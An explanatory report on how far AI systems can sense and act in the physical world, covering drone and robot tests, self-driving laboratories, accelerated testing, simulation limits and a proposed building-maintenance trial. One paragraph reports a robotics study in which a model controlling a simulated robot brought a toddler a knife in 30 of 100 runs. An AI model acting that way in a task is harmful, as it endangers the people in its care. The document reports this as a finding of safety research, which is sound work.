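Engineers at Andon Labs wrote a reference solution to each part with help from coding agents, then tested 15 models in simulation. Claude Fable 5 did best. In ten runs, it matched the reference at least once on every part except the 3D model, where its best score was about 47% of the reference. Its average performance reached the reference on only three parts. On the real drone, it followed a person more closely than the engineers' program did, but it couldn't fly between rooms. Errors in its map carried over into its estimates of position, and in one flight it mistook a wall for a doorway.

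The drone's camera worked, so Fable 5 didn't fail for lack of a sensor. The engineers' solution shows that the videos contained enough information to make a usable map. In another part of the test, Fable 5 used the grout lines between floor tiles, which no one had pointed out to it, to work out the camera's tilt to within four degrees. The test was limited to slow flight in one office with few people, and newer models may do better.

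Misreading a scene can be dangerous. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version. With the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in a home. But it shows that a model that judges a described scene well may not do so when it has to interpret the scene from pictures.

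Price will limit the spread of robots even where they work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three-quarters of physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, the cost-competitive share would take 40 years to reach 10%. A cheaper model would reduce the $115 in tokens but not the price of the motors.

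### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, machines run it, and the software uses the measurements to choose the next one. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, for example, mixes and heats powders to make new materials, then examines the products with X-rays. If a recipe fails, its software proposes another. In 2023, its builders reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. A group including the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave argued that none of them was new, partly because they thought the automated analysis of the X-ray data was wrong. The laboratory could make its own observations, but people had to correct its analysis of them.

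Language models can now fill the same role. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, had designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making a protein without living cells. The best mixture cut the cost of making the protein by 40%. People still chose the protein, built the laboratory, handled the chemicals and improved the procedures.

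Within a project, the AI system in these laboratories chooses which mixture to test next, and so which measurement it gets. This contradicts the claim that somebody else always decides what data an AI system gets. But the system can only choose experiments that its machines can do, so one that can mix 36,000 liquids can't choose to observe how a mouse behaves.

### Waiting for results

Many observations take time, whether a person or an AI system requests them. Testing directly whether a bridge coating lasts ten years outdoors takes ten years, and testing whether a cancer treatment improves survival after five years takes five. Genewein and colleagues accept that interfaces with the physical world will matter greatly, in addition to computing power, but they do not forecast robotics in their study.

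Running more tests at once shortens some delays. If researchers need to see 100 heart attacks, and 1% of patients have one each year, they can follow 1,000 patients for ten years or 10,000 for one. But if a drug's side effect takes eight years to develop, following a million patients for one year won't reveal it.

Engineers can sometimes speed up the process itself. Many kinds of chemical ageing proceed at a rate proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the absolute temperature, E the energy the reaction needs to get going, and k a physical constant. Raising the temperature from T₁ to T₂ therefore speeds up ageing by a factor of

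exp[(E/k) · (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a typical value for electronic parts, a part ages about 96 times as fast at 85°C as at 25°C, so a test equivalent to ten years takes 38 days. The calculation fails if the heat causes a different kind of damage, such as softening a plastic that would have cracked at room temperature. Plant breeders can similarly grow up to six generations of spring wheat in a year under long hours of artificial light, but they still need a real or well-simulated dry summer to learn how a variety copes with one.

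A more capable AI could save the most time by choosing better experiments. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. If AI raised that to one in two, companies would need to test two drugs per approval instead of ten, though each successful drug would take as long as before.

Simulation can replace some physical trials, but the data-processing inequality limits it too. A simulator computes its results from what its builders already know, so it can reveal consequences they hadn't worked out but can't supply a fact about the world that was missing from its design. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), a study of agents that write programs for robots, gives a clear example. Its researchers had an agent develop a program for plugging in a charger under six conditions, then ran each finished program 30 times on a real robot:

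| Help available to the agent | Success rate | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Written advice on request | 60% | 5.9 hours |
| Advice and videos of human hands on request | 73% | 3.8 hours |
| Advice and demonstrations with the robot's arms on request | 87% | 3.7 hours |
| The same advice and robot demonstrations, all given at the start | 53% | 7.2 hours |
| Robot demonstrations first, then practice only in simulation | 0% | 3.5 hours |
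| Advice, robot demonstrations and simulation, all on request | 100% | 2.6 hours |

The program developed only in simulation never grasped the plug. The real depth camera can't measure objects very close to it, but the simulator didn't reproduce this limit, so the agent wrote code that relied on measurements the robot would not have. Simulation seems to have saved time when the agent could switch between the simulator and the robot. But each condition produced only one program, so the 30 trials measure how reliable that program was, and some of the differences between conditions could be luck.

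Data that nobody has fully used can also replace new observations. The agents that searched DNA databases for new enzyme systems needed no fresh samples, because biologists had already sequenced the organisms. Figure's recordings of human behaviour helped its robots work in homes from which the company had no data. Existing data can replace many new observations, but only when it contains the answer. It also does little to extend forecasts of chaotic systems, because small measurement errors keep growing.

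### Having sensors and knowing where to look

Most of the systems described here had good sensors, which people had chosen and installed. But the systems had trouble interpreting what the sensors recorded, moving precisely, and sometimes deciding what to examine next.

Agents already make some of these decisions within a task. With the charger, the agent chose when to ask for a demonstration and did better than when it received everything at the start. The researchers then used this approach on eight tasks. During development, a person could reset the scene at most ten times per task, not counting resets for demonstrations. The finished programs ran with no person or model involved and succeeded in 221 of 240 trials.

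Other results suggest that choosing where to look is still a weakness. In Galbot's navigation tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 92% of the time when it followed directions and 82% when it had to search for an object, and it took long detours while searching. The two tests differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough. Zhou and colleagues compared giving the model a full map of distances with letting it look up the position of any point it chose. It succeeded in 27 of 40 trials with the map and 24 of 40 with the lookup tool. That difference could easily be chance, but the model used 25% more tokens with the lookup tool.

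None of these tests measures whether an agent would notice that it needs an observation nobody has provided for. In the pump example, the agent would have to realise that a temperature sensor can't reveal a cracked bearing. Thinking of the crack is harder than working out whether to inspect for it. If the chance of a crack is 1% and a breakdown would cost $50,000, the expected loss is $500, so a $200 inspection that finds 90% of cracks is worth paying for if repairs are cheap. People miss such things too, which is why factories learn so much from breakdowns.

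Today's AI systems therefore have senses only where someone has connected them, and they haven't been shown to notice reliably when one is missing. Adding senses is mostly a matter of equipment and permission, but noticing that one is missing takes judgement, and that problem may last longer.

A trial in a working building could test whether an AI agent has senses and hands of its own. For six months, the agent would have the building's sensor data, a mobile robot, a budget for instruments and one instruction, to keep everything working. Engineers would secretly introduce 60 harmless faults. Installed sensors would register 20 of them, such as an overheating boiler. Another 20, such as a slow leak in a storeroom, would be visible only to someone who went to look. Detecting the last 20 would require an instrument the building didn't have. Experienced caretakers would look after similar buildings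 with the same faults, equipment and budget. The researchers would record every time a person helped the agent, including by picking up a fallen robot.

Whenever the agent missed a fault, the researchers would tell it which room to visit or which instrument to buy, without saying what was wrong. If it then found the fault, it could make the observation but hadn't known where to look. If it still missed the fault, the problem would be its perception or its robot. If the agent found all three kinds of fault as often as the caretakers did, with no more help than they needed, Srinivasan's claim about senses would no longer hold for this kind of work.
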